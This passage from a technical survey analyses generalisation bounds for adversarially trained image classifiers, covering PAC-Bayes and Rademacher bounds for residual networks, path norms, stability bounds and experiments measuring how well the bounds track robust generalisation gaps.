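If the largest pixel value in the data were only 0.5, the first figure would be 6.3%, which is still small. The figure could also fall to zero if the attacker has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, because no altered image can then have a larger norm than an all-white one, and $D=55.4$ holds for both clean and attacked images.

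The same comparison puts the lower bound of Yin and colleagues for neural networks in perspective. They proved that if the product of the spectral norms may be as large as $r$, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is at least a constant times

$$r\left(\frac{\|X\|_F}{m}+\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}\right),$$

where $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel values in the training set. The $\sqrt n$ in the second term looks like a heavy penalty for high-dimensional images. But if pixel values are near 1, the first term is about $\sqrt{n/m}$, and the second is again only about 3% of it.

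Any larger difference between the clean and the robust bound must therefore come from the weights or the margin. For a single network, the weights are the same in both bounds, so it must come from the margin. The network of Schmidt and colleagues generalised far worse under attack than on clean images, and the bounds can account for this only if the worst-case margins are much smaller than the clean ones.

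The proportion by which an attack lowers a margin depends on the image. In the two-pixel network, the worst-case attack lowers the margin of a cat at $(0.90,\ 0.20)$ from 4.60 to 4.29, which raises $1/\gamma$ by 7%. The margin of the cat at $(0.50,\ 0.70)$ falls from 0.20 to $-0.11$, which is below every positive $\gamma$.

An ordinary network tested on clean images and a robust network tested under attack also differ in their weights, and Xiao, Sun and Luo suspect that this difference matters most. They conclude that the additional terms in earlier robust bounds were by-products of the proofs and do not explain why robust generalisation is poor. Their theorem supports the first claim, because its bound does not contain those terms. It cannot show why robust generalisation is poor, because the generalisation gap could grow fivefold while the bound rises by 3%, and for real CIFAR-10 networks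 the bound is far above 100%.

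## Can those bounds be extended to residual networks?

The bounds can be extended, at least to a simplified residual network, because the key lemma behind the robust bound does not depend on the architecture. A weight-perturbation bound limits how far a residual network's clean margins move when its weights change. By the lemma, the same bound holds for worst-case margins once $|x|$ is replaced with $|x|+\varepsilon$.

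Xiao, Sun and Luo derived such a bound for the following model:

$$f^1(x)=W_1x,\qquad f^i(x)=W_i\,\phi\big(f^{i-1}(x)\big)+f^{i-1}(x)\quad\text{for } i=2,\dots,d.$$

Each layer after the first adds a correction to its input, and a single weight matrix computes that correction.

### Adding one to every norm

Let $s_i$ be the spectral norm of $W_i$ and $u_i$ the spectral norm of the noise added to it. Let $\Delta_i$ be the length of the resulting change in the output of layer $i$. The layer-by-layer argument for plain networks still applies, except that the shortcut also passes on the change it receives. Hence

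$$\Delta_i\ \le\ (s_i+u_i+1)\,\Delta_{i-1}+u_i\,\big|f^{i-1}(x)\big|.$$

The signal itself grows by a factor of at most $s_i+1$ per layer, for the same reason. If $u_i\le s_i/d$ in every layer, repeating the argument over all layers gives

$$|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)|\ \le\ e\,|x|\prod_{i=1}^{d}(s_i+1)\,\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{u_i}{s_i+1}.$$

This is the bound for plain networks with every $s_i$ replaced by $s_i+1$. In an example with ten blocks acting on a single positive number, the bound exceeds the actual change in output by only a factor of $e$. If every weight is 0.1, each block multiplies the number by 1.1, so an input of 1 becomes 2.594. Raising one weight to 0.11 raises the output by 0.0236, while the bound allows a change of 0.0641.

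Theorem 9 of Xiao, Sun and Luo makes the same replacement in the generalisation bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network of this type satisfies

$$R_0\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi_{\mathrm{RN}}+\ln\frac{dm}{\delta}}{\gamma^2m}}\right),\qquad \Phi_{\mathrm{RN}}=\prod_{i=1}^{d}(s_i+1)^2\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(s_i+1)^2}.$$

As in the feedforward case, the attack changes only $B$ to $B+\varepsilon$ and the clean margins to worst-case ones.

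### A missing step in the proof

The appendix proves the perturbation bound and then states the theorem, but omits the intermediate step of choosing the noise and calculating the divergence from the prior. The feedforward version of that step does not work for residual networks.

Neyshabur and colleagues could use equal noise in every layer because rescaling the layers of a plain ReLU network to equal spectral norms leaves its output unchanged. In a residual network, the same rescaling changes the output because it doesn't rescale the shortcuts. For example, suppose two layers each have a single weight of 1, and the input is 1. Doubling the first weight and halving the second leaves the output of a plain network at 1. If both layers have shortcuts, the output is $(1+1)(1+1)=4$ before the change and $(1+2)(1+0.5)=4.5$ after it.

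Without the rescaling, equal noise in all layers leads to a different bound. It contains

$$\Big(\sum_i\frac{1}{s_i+1}\Big)^2\sum_i\|W_i\|_F^2\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad d^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{(s_i+1)^2}.$$

The two expressions match if all the norms are equal, but not in general. With nine layers of norm 0.1 and one of norm 9, all of rank one, the expression on the left is about 63 times as large as the one on the right.

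### Repairing the proof

The following repair is not in the paper. It gives layer $i$ noise in proportion to $s_i+1$. Write $t_i=s_i+1$ and $T=t_1t_2\cdots t_d$, and let the noise in layer $i$ have standard deviation

$$\sigma_i=c\,t_i,\qquad c=\frac{\gamma}{4\sqrt2\,e\,d\,(B+\varepsilon)\,T\sqrt{h\ln(4dh)}}.$$

With probability at least one half, $u_i\le\sigma_i\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$ in every layer. Each ratio $u_i/t_i$ is then at most $c\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}$, so the worst-case margin between any two classes changes by at most

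$$2e\,(B+\varepsilon)\,T\cdot d\,c\sqrt{2h\ln(4dh)}=\frac{\gamma}{2},$$

which is what the PAC-Bayes step needs. If the prior has the same standard deviations, the divergence is

$$\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{2\sigma_i^2}=\frac{16e^2\,(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(4dh)}{\gamma^2}\;T^2\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{t_i^2}.$$

The last part is exactly $\Phi_{\mathrm{RN}}$, so the repair recovers the main term of the theorem.

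The perturbation bound also assumed that the noise is small, but its proof works under the weaker condition $u_i\le t_i/d$, which holds here whenever $\gamma\le4e(B+\varepsilon)T$. For a larger $\gamma$, the generalisation bound holds trivially, because no training image can have a margin above $\sqrt2\,BT$ and so $\hat R_\gamma$ is 100%.

One difficulty remains. The feedforward proof keeps the prior independent of the trained weights with a list of possible values for one number, the common spectral norm. The repair needs such a list for every layer. Steps of a factor $1+1/d$ are fine enough, since over $d$ layers the rounding errors multiply to at most $e$. Each $t_i$ is at least 1, and the bound is vacuous if any $s_i$ exceeds $\gamma\sqrt m/(B+\varepsilon)$. The number of values per layer is therefore about

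$$N\approx d\,\ln\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\sqrt m}{B+\varepsilon}\Big).$$

There are $N^d$ combinations, and making the bound hold for all of them at once adds $d\ln N$ to the divergence:

$$R_0\ \le\ \hat R_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2d^2h\ln(dh)\,\Phi_{\mathrm{RN}}}{\gamma^2m}+\frac{d\ln N+\ln\frac m\delta}{m}}\right).$$

The published theorem also has a factor of $1/\gamma^2$ on its logarithmic term. The derivation does not give this factor, but the term is usually small with or without it.

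The additional term grows with depth but is small. The first layer has no shortcut, so no training margin can exceed $\sqrt2\,B\,s_1t_2\cdots t_d$. If $\gamma$ is below this limit, the numerator of the main term, divided by $\gamma^2$, is at least $\tfrac12d^2h\ln(dh)$. For ten layers of ten units, 50,000 images and $\gamma=B+\varepsilon$, this lower bound is about 2,300. The lists have $N=58$ values per layer, so $d\ln N$ is about 41. The theorem therefore holds with a small correction.

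### What ten blocks do to the bound

The effect of adding one to every norm depends strongly on the size of the norms. The following table gives the squared product of the factors for ten layers or blocks with equal norms.

| Spectral norm of each matrix | Plain network | Residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $4^{10}$, about 1.05 million |
| 0.5 | about $10^{-6}$ | about 3,300 |
| 0.1 | $10^{-20}$ | about 6.7 |

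The tiny norm products of plain networks give them no advantage, because the bound depends on the ratio of the product to the margin, and their margins are tiny too. A plain network with norms of 0.1 shrinks its input at least ten-billionfold over ten layers. A residual network can have small norms and still pass on a signal of normal size.

But the norms have to fall as the network gets deeper. With 45 blocks, as in WRN-94-16, a norm of 0.1 per block gives a squared product of about 5,300. If every norm is at most $1/d$, the squared product stays below $e^2\approx7.4$ at any depth.

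The factor $s_i+1$ covers the worst case, in which the correction points in the same direction as the signal. A block that multiplies positive numbers by 1.1 and one that multiplies them by 0.9 both have a correction of norm 0.1. Ten blocks of the first kind increase a signal to 2.59 times its original size and ten of the second reduce it to 0.35 times, but the product in the bound is the same for both.

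### From the model to a real wide residual network

The model of Xiao, Sun and Luo is much simpler than a WRN-28-10, as they acknowledge. Every layer, including the last, has a shortcut, so every layer must have as many units as there are classes (ten for CIFAR-10). Using an ordinary final layer removes this restriction and contributes a factor of $s_d$ instead of $s_d+1$. Most of the other differences are also routine to handle.

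| Part of a real network | Change to the proof | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Two convolutions per block | Factor $1+s_is_i'$ instead of $1+s_i$ | Routine |
| 1×1 convolution on a shortcut | Its spectral norm replaces the 1 | Routine |
| Batch normalisation with fixed statistics | Scaling enters the norms, shifts become biases | Routine |
| Final averaging over 8×8 positions | Factor of 1/8 | Routine |
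| Convolutions written as large matrices | None, but the bound becomes far larger | Needs a better argument |

With two convolutions per block, the change received through the correction passes through both matrices, hence the product $s_is_i'$. If every convolution has a norm of 0.1, the squared product for ten blocks falls from 6.7 to 1.2. No shortcut separates the two convolutions, so for ReLU networks the old rescaling still works inside a block and can make their norms equal. Noise in proportion to $\sqrt{1+s_is_i'}$ in both convolutions then completes the argument. The sum in the spectral complexity becomes

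$$\sum_i\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2+\|W_i'\|_F^2}{1+s_is_i'}.$$

During training, batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the rest of the batch, and a bound for single images does not cover this dependence. At test time it only multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds another. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) therefore treat it as an ordinary layer in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*. They turn the added constants into weights by giving the network an extra input that always equals one. The same method works here if the shortcuts carry that input to every block. The bound must use the norms after the rescaling, which can be much larger than the convolution's own norms if a channel's values vary little.

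Extending the bounds to pooling takes no new idea, because when 64 numbers change by a vector of Euclidean length d, their average changes by at most d/8. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *On Tighter Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, also show, for clean images, that common forms of padding and pooling do not increase their bound.

Some robust networks also differ in their activation function, using SiLU instead of ReLU. Rescaling layers does not work for SiLU, even in a plain network. The repaired proof for the simple model works without rescaling and only requires that the activation is zero at zero and has a bounded slope. SiLU's slope is at most about 1.1, so the factor becomes $1+1.1\,s_i$.

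Convolutions cause the most trouble. The theorem technically applies to them, since every convolution is a matrix multiplication, but the matrices are very large. In the first stage of WRN-28-10, which has 160 channels of 32×32 positions, the matrix is 163,840 × 163,840, so the width $h$ is 163,840 rather than 160. The matrix also repeats each of the 230,400 weights at up to 1,024 positions, which raises the squared Frobenius norm by a factor of nearly 1,024.

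Adding noise to the 230,400 weights themselves avoids most of this. A 3×3 convolution is a sum of nine shifted 1×1 convolutions, so the spectral norm of the noise is at most the sum of nine norms of 160×160 matrices. Ignoring logarithms, this lowers the first-stage contribution to the divergence by a factor of about $1{,}024^2/9^2$, or 13,000. The argument also works under attack, because it changes only the perturbation bound that the key lemma relies on. Li and colleagues use the structure of convolutions differently, deriving a clean bound for convolutional networks with orthogonal filters that depends on filter size instead of layer width.

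### Covering numbers for ResNet-34

A bound for a more realistic residual network already existed for clean images. In *Why ResNet Works?*, He, Liu and Tao (2019) analysed the 34-layer ResNet, which has two-convolution blocks and 16 shortcuts, three of them with a weight matrix. They bounded the covering number of the whole network by a product with one factor per weight matrix. A matrix contributes the same way whether it is on the main path or on a shortcut, and a shortcut without weights contributes a factor of 1.

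A shortcut without weights adds no factor of its own to the bound, but it can enlarge the signal that reaches later layers, and their factors depend on the size of that signal. He, Liu and Tao's conclusion that shortcuts need not make a network more complex if the number of weight matrices stays the same is therefore too strong as a statement about the size of the bound. They also call the influence of the shortcuts on the main path an open problem.

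The printed limit on the squared length of the signal also needs a correction. It grows by a factor of $1+s^2s'^2$ for each block with an ordinary shortcut, but the factor should be $(1+ss')^2$. For example, if both matrices leave a non-negative signal unchanged, the block doubles the signal, so the squared length grows by a factor of four, but the printed factor is only two. Over the 13 blocks with ordinary shortcuts, the printed limit can be too small by a factor of up to $2^{13}=8{,}192$. The correction makes the bound larger but does not undermine the approach.

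Like the proof of Bartlett and colleagues, this one holds each layer's inputs fixed and so does not cover attacks. Xiao, Fan and colleagues, whose proof does, state their theorem only for fully connected networks. Their lemma on worst-case losses applies to any architecture, so a version for the simple residual model should follow. If the norm of each layer $k$ is at most $M_k$, replacing $W_j$ with $W_j'$ changes the output by at most

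$$|x|\,\|W_j-W_j'\|\prod_{k\ne j}(M_k+1).$$

If the limits on the layers' norms are fixed in advance, the proof does not need the rescaling. A trained network's norms are not known in advance, however, so extending the proof to one would again require a list of values for every layer.

The result would be much looser than the repaired PAC-Bayes bound, because Xiao, Fan and colleagues limit Frobenius norms instead of spectral norms. A matrix that scales 640 directions by a factor of 0.1 has a spectral norm of 0.1 but a Frobenius norm of 2.53. Over ten blocks, using the Frobenius norm would raise the squared product from 6.7 to about $9\times10^{10}$.

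Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, extended Rademacher bounds to sums and compositions of functions and to convolutions, again for clean images. Their bounds depend on the Lipschitz constants of the layers and on how far the convolution weights move from their starting values. In their experiments, they could constrain both substantially before the networks fit the training data less well. Large norms are therefore partly a result of how people train residual networks rather than a requirement of the task.

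### A margin for every layer

Bounds for networks of any block design under attack date back to 2019. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, consider any classifier built as a chain of functions $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and a residual block can be one of those functions. They disturb the output of every function at once,

$$h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\,|h_{i-1}|,$$

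where $h_0$ is the image. The all-layer margin $m(x,y)$ is the smallest value of $\sqrt{\sum_i|\delta_i|^2}$ that makes the classifier wrong. For classifiers without training errors, the error on new images is at most of order

$$\frac{\sum_iC_i}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m(x_j,y_j)^2}}$$

up to logarithms and a small further term, where $n$ is the number of training images and $C_i$ measures the complexity of the functions allowed in position $i$.

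The complexities $C_i$ are added instead of multiplied. In the simple residual model, the shortcut does not raise $C_i$, because subtracting one version of a block from another cancels the shortcut and leaves $(W_i-W_i')\phi(x)$, as in a plain network. The shortcuts can therefore affect the bound only through the all-layer margin.

Wei and Ma extend the method to attacks by taking the worst case in the neighbourhood of each training image. They designed a training algorithm that increases the all-layer margin, and report that it improved both the clean and the robust accuracy of wide residual networks on CIFAR. But a guarantee would require finding the smallest harmful disturbance over all layers and all permitted changes to the image. A search may miss it, which would make the margin look too large and the bound too small.

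### Path norms

The path norm of Gonon and colleagues avoids the rescaling problem in another way. A path leads from one input to one output and follows a single connection at each layer. The path norm multiplies the weights along each path and sums the absolute values of these products over all paths. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving those out of it leaves each product unchanged, so there is no need to normalise the layers first.

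A shortcut is a connection with a weight of 1. Ten blocks that act on a single number with weights of 0.1 have 1,024 paths, because a path can go through either the shortcut or the correction in each block. The path norm is $(1+0.1)^{10}\approx2.59$, the same as the product of the factors $s_i+1$. In wider networks, the path norm can be much smaller than a product of layer norms, and it is never larger if those norms are measured by the largest row sum.

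The bound covers ReLU networks with any arrangement of shortcuts, convolutions, pooling and batch normalisation, but the proof does not cover the SiLU activation function. The bound grows in proportion to the path norm and roughly with the square root of the depth. After some adjustments for pooling, one pass through the network gives the path norm, using the absolute values of the weights and an image of ones as input. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on ImageNet, the path norm is $1.3\times10^{30}$, but it would have to be about 10 for the bound to be informative. Removing most of the weights step by step reduced it to about $10^{17}$.

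The theorem applies to clean images and gives a guarantee under attack only indirectly. Changing each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$ moves each score by at most $\varepsilon$ times the path norm, so the clean margins must be larger by twice that amount. With a path norm of $10^{30}$, no margin is large enough.

A later result fits the key lemma better. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, compare two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ on the same image. If $P(\theta)$ lists the weights of all paths and no weight changes sign, the outputs differ by at most

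$$\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|P(\theta)-P(\theta')\|_1.$$

This is a weight-perturbation bound for real residual networks. The same bound holds for worst-case margins with $\|x\|_\infty$ replaced by $\|x\|_\infty+\varepsilon$, which follows from the argument of the key lemma.

The condition on signs prevents direct use in the PAC-Bayes proof, because Gaussian noise flips the signs of some weights. Gonon and colleagues suggest a covering argument, which can treat each pattern of signs separately. But a network with $p$ weights has $2^p$ patterns, which adds $p\ln 2$ to the logarithm of the covering number. For WRN-28-10, this added term is 25 million. Even for clean images, Gonon and colleagues expect bounds obtained this way to be looser than their earlier one.

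### Infinitely deep and wide networks

Some researchers study residual networks in the limit of infinite depth, where the sequence of blocks turns into a differential equation. Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, analyse blocks of the form

$$x^{l+1}=x^l+\frac TL\Big[W^l\psi\big(V^lx^l+b^l\big)+c^l\Big],$$

where $L$ is the number of blocks, $T$ is a constant and $\psi$ is the activation function. If all weights stay within fixed limits, the main term of their bound does not depend on $L$. The ten-block example suggests why: when each correction has a norm of at most $a/L$, the product of the factors is at most $(1+a/L)^L\le e^a$.

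Their bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$ in the number of training images $m$, both for a finite number of blocks and in the limit of infinitely many. An earlier result covering both cases shrank only like $1/\sqrt[4]m$, so halving it took 16 times as many training images instead of four. Huang, Sun and Wu also describe a bound by E, Ma and Wang that uses a weighted path norm and does not depend explicitly on depth. All of these results are for clean images. Standard wide residual networks also lack the factor $T/L$, and ordinary training does not force the norms of the corrections to fall in inverse proportion to depth.

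*Generalization of Scaled Deep ResNets in the Mean-Field Regime* (2024) lets the width go to infinity as well and describes the weights by a probability distribution. The Rademacher complexity is then at most of order $\beta\sqrt{r/n}$, where $\beta$ scales the output, $n$ is the number of training examples and $r$ limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before training. The theorem requires $r$ to be of order $1/\sqrt n$, so it applies only when training changes the distribution little. It bounds the ordinary classification error, not the error under attack. *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023) uses infinite-width methods to study adversarial training, but it focuses on the loss of robustness late in training.

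Recent work on robust bounds mostly covers simpler architectures. *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024) uses plain feedforward networks, as do Xiao, Fan and colleagues in the 2026 version of their paper. *Bridging the Gap* (2024) tries to bring robust Rademacher bounds for deep networks closer to the clean ones. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Network* (2024) applies the PAC-Bayes method to networks that process graphs instead of images. None of the four proves a robust bound for a complete wide residual network with its convolutions, projection shortcuts and batch normalisation.

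## Do the bounds explain how real robust networks behave?

The bounds capture some of the differences between networks of the same design but not those between networks of different designs, and they are too large to guarantee anything. Xiao, Sun and Luo computed them for VGG-19, a convolutional network with 19 weight layers and no shortcuts. The clean columns below are for ordinary training and unaltered images, and the robust columns are for adversarial training and attacked images.

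| Dataset | Clean gap | Clean bound | Robust gap | Robust bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^{4}$ | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^{4}$ |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^{9}$ | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

All six bounds are vacuous, because a bound of 1 already allows an error of 100%. The bound falls as the inverse square root of the number of training images, so with the same weights and margins, it would take about $2\times10^{26}$ images to bring the robust CIFAR-10 bound down to 1.

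Much of the excess comes from the product of the spectral norms, because the signal from a real image rarely lies in the direction of greatest stretch at every layer. If each of the 19 layers stretched real signals by only a third of its spectral norm, the product would be too large by a factor of $3^{19}$, or about 1.2 billion.

Xiao, Sun and Luo acknowledge that the bounds are far too large, but still find them useful because they change with the difficulty of the task. In the table, both the bound and the gap increase from MNIST to CIFAR-100 and from clean to robust training. The six results form 15 pairs, and in 13 of them the result with the larger gap also has the larger bound.

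The sizes of the changes match less well. On MNIST the robust gap is 8.6 times the clean gap, but the bound is only 2.4 times as large. On CIFAR-100 the robust gap is 3.3 times the clean gap, but the bound is 49 times as large. Robust MNIST and clean CIFAR-10 have almost the same gap, yet their bounds differ by a factor of about 41,000.

### How large is the bound for a residual network?

Xiao, Sun and Luo computed no value for a residual network. But because the layer norms also limit the training margins, the main term of their residual bound is always at least

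$$\sqrt{\frac{d^2h\ln(dh)}{2m}}.$$

This is about 7, or 700%, for a network with 28 layers of 640 units and 50,000 training images, whatever its weights. The constant in the proof would make it larger.

Real weights make the bound much larger. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, report the logarithm of the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which is roughly 50 to 100 for an 18-layer residual network and 140 to 200 for WRN-28-10. If these are natural logarithms, the product for WRN-28-10 is at least $10^{60}$. The residual bound uses spectral norms, which can be much smaller, so this figure only gives an idea of the scale.

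### Does adversarial training raise spectral complexity?

Xiao, Sun and Luo suggest that robust generalisation is poor because adversarial training produces weights with a higher spectral complexity. On CIFAR-10, the robust bound is 45 times the clean one. Replacing $B$ with $B+\varepsilon$ increases the bound by about 3%, so weights and margins together must account for the remaining factor of about 43. The published values do not show how much of this factor comes from the weights and how much from the margins.

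Xiao, Fan and colleagues measured the weight norms and margins separately in experiments with 88 VGG networks of 11 to 19 layers. They divided the product of the weights' Frobenius norms by the margin, which they defined as the value that 95% of training images exceed. For adversarially trained networks, they measured margins on images attacked with PGD. The ratio was consistently higher after adversarial training. Smaller margins contributed modestly to the increase, but most of it came from the weights.

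Adversarial training therefore increases weight norms, at least in VGG networks that fit almost all their adversarial training examples. The experiments do not show the same for the best wide residual networks, which are trained with weight averaging and millions of generated images to prevent such overfitting. The experiments also concern Frobenius norms, while the original claim was about spectral complexity.

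Xiao, Fan and colleagues then compared the clean and robust gaps of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean gap | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.45% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 26.34% | 58.90% |

The ordinary network has no robust gap only because it gets every attacked image wrong, in both training and testing. Xiao, Fan and colleagues attribute the rise from 10.45% to 26.34% to larger weight norms. They attribute the further rise, to 58.90%, to factors that do not depend on the weights and are larger in their robust bound than in the clean one.

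The second explanation is weak. Most of the difference between those factors is the network's width, which appears in the upper bound but not the lower bound, so it may be only an artifact of the proof. The 26.34% and 58.90% also belong to the same network, so its weights cannot explain the difference. Smaller margins under attack could explain it, but the comparison does not test this because it uses the same ratio of norms to margin for both gaps.

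### Do larger norms cause the larger gap?

Adversarial training changes the weights, the margins and the decision boundary at once, so a rise in both the norms and the robust gap does not show that one causes the other. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, is a more direct test, and Xiao, Fan and colleagues found that it reduced both the norm product and the robust gap.

But stronger weight decay also made the networks fit their training images less well. The gap was smallest for settings between about 0.003 and 0.007, while training error kept rising. At 0.009 the network had learned nothing, and its error was 90% on both training and test images, which left almost no gap. The gap can therefore shrink because training accuracy falls, even when accuracy on new images doesn't improve.

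Even the smallest norm product they observed with adversarial training, $6.01\times10^{12}$, was about three times the value for ordinary training. They suspect that networks with small norms cannot fit the attacked images, so training has to find large weights, which generalise poorly. Testing this would require changing the norms while keeping the fit to the training attacks the same. Farnia and colleagues obtained gains by limiting spectral norms, which suggests that the norms matter but does not isolate this mechanism either.

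*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) provides evidence against a simple causal link between low complexity and robust generalisation. It compares adversarially trained networks that learned true labels with others that learned random ones. Under several norm and flatness measures, the networks with random labels could appear less complex, although learning random labels cannot help them classify new images. Low complexity by these measures is therefore not enough for good robust generalisation. However, in Bartlett and colleagues' AlexNet experiment on clean images, the normalised margins did distinguish true labels from random ones.

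### A test on 1,344 networks

Kim and colleagues tested many such measures on a much larger scale. They trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10, varying eight settings, including the architecture, the training method, the use of extra photographs and early stopping. The robust gaps under ten steps of PGD ranged from 0% to 70%.

They compared the networks in pairs and calculated Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the network with the higher measure always has the larger gap, −1 if it always has the smaller gap, and 0 if the two happen equally often. In the first four rows below, the networks compared differ in only one setting.

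| What differs | Spectral norm product | Frobenius norm product | Path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Training method | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Extra photographs | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Early stopping | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Any settings | −0.13 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.37 means that the measure orders about 68% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The spectral product, which the bound of Xiao, Sun and Luo relies on, performs close to guessing in every row. The Frobenius product does better except when the architecture changes. The correlations behind all of these averages vary widely between settings.

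Part of the remaining correlation may reflect how well the networks fit their training attacks. When Kim and colleagues compared only networks with similar loss on attacked training images, the correlation was 0.11 for the Frobenius product, 0.10 for the spectral product and 0.25 for the path norm. The path norm's correlation reached 0.68 in another analysis that accounted for this loss, so its usefulness depends heavily on which networks are compared.

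The results for more than 100 published networks from RobustBench are no better. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.10 for the Frobenius product and 0.02 for the path norm. Comparing only networks of the same architecture raised the path norm's correlation to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues suspect that differences in activation functions and training data also affect the norms.

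These experiments tested norms and margins separately, not the ratio in the bound. The results for margins are mixed. A larger margin improves the bound, and networks did tend to have smaller gaps when their lowest-margin training images had larger margins under attack. But when Kim and colleagues measured margins in probabilities and averaged them over all attacked training images, larger margins went with larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.79. This can happen because a network that has memorised its training attacks is very confident on them but still fails on new ones.

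Among networks with similar loss, the best predictor of the generalisation gap was the size of the gradient with respect to the input, with a correlation of −0.35. Networks with larger gradients tended to have smaller gaps, which is the opposite of what we would expect if smoother networks always generalised better.

### Network size, overfitting and generated data

A useful theory of robust generalisation would explain three results from the CIFAR-10 experiments: larger networks reach higher robust accuracy on new images, robustness declines late in training, and training on generated images improves robustness.

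The norm-based bounds get the effect of size wrong. From WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, the factor $\sqrt{d^2h\ln(dh)}$ alone grows by a factor of 3.4 if the width $h$ is the largest number of channels. The norms grow as well. If Kim and colleagues used natural logarithms, the product of Frobenius norms is at least $10^{17}$ times larger for WRN-28-10 than for the 18-layer network, yet WRN-28-10 is more robust. A larger network fits more of its training attacks, which lowers the first term of the bound, but by at most 1. *Does Order Matter* (2026) looks for a link between robust generalisation and the law of robustness, which does favour large networks.

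The bounds can partly capture robust overfitting. They contain no variable for training time, but the norms and margins change as training continues, so the bounds can rise with the generalisation gap. The early-stopping row above suggests that the Frobenius product often rises with it. The bounds cannot predict when overfitting will begin, because they are computed from weights that training has already produced.

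The bounds also correctly imply that more data helps, but they get the rate wrong. With everything else unchanged, four times as many images would halve the bounds, but it takes about 20 times as many to halve the data term in Bartoldson and colleagues' formula. Xiao, Fan and colleagues found that increasing the CIFAR-100 training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised VGG-19's robust accuracy only from 12% to 21%. If the network fitted nearly all its training attacks at both sizes, the gap between training and test robust accuracy shrank by about a tenth, whereas the factor $1/\sqrt m$ fell by more than half.

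A bound computed from generated images applies to new images from the same generator, not to photographs. It also has no term for image quality, which mattered a great deal in the experiments of Wang, Pang and colleagues.

### Stability of the training algorithm

Stability theory measures how much replacing one training image would change the trained network. If the change would be very small, the generalisation gap must be small too. The resulting bounds depend on the training algorithm, so they include the number of training steps $T$.

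For smooth losses, a standard stability bound is of order $L\alpha T/n$, where $L$ limits the slope of the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, $T$ is the number of training steps and $n$ is the number of training images. Xiao et al. point out that this bound does not match the poor generalisation of adversarial training. One likely reason is that the worst-case loss is not smooth, even if the ordinary loss is.

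A linear classifier shows why. If the score for "cat" is $3x_1+wx_2$, the attack lowers it to

$$3x_1+wx_2-\varepsilon(3+|w|).$$

For $x_2=0.70$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the slope of this expression with respect to $w$ is 0.669 when $w$ is positive and 0.731 when it is negative. The slope jumps at zero because the attacker reverses the direction of its change to the second pixel. A smooth activation function such as SiLU does not remove this kind of jump.

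For non-smooth convex losses, the stability bound becomes $L\alpha\sqrt T+L\alpha T/n$, and its first term does not shrink with more data. For 200 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, $\sqrt T$ is about 280 and $T/n$ about 1.6, so the first term dominates. The bound therefore allows for a large robust gap, but it also implies that more images hardly help, which contradicts the experiments. It also assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have. Xiao et al. judge that both bounds explain little about adversarial generalisation.

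*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) develops training algorithms that are stable despite the non-smooth loss, to reduce robust overfitting. Stability bounds thus describe the effect of long training more directly than norm-based bounds do. They give less information about architecture, because they absorb the effects of width, depth and shortcuts into constants such as $L$.

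### Bounds below 100%

Some PAC-Bayes bounds are not vacuous. They apply to a network that draws its weights at random each time it classifies an image. Their proofs therefore don't need the step from a random network back to a fixed one, which introduces the product of spectral norms.

Dziugaite and Roy obtained an informative bound for clean images in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017). They started from trained weights, then adjusted the weights and the noise to minimise the bound. On a two-class version of MNIST, one network with random noise in its weights had a test error of 3.4% and a bound of 16.1%. With random labels, the bound was 135.2%, so it correctly gave no guarantee.

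Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, in *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions*, a 2023 workshop paper, obtained the first such bounds under attack. The full version is *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (2024). Their method also adds Gaussian noise to each image many times and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. This technique, randomised smoothing, certifies that no change of l2 length below $R$ alters the prediction if

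$$\Phi^{-1}(p)\ \ge\ \frac{R}{\sigma}.$$

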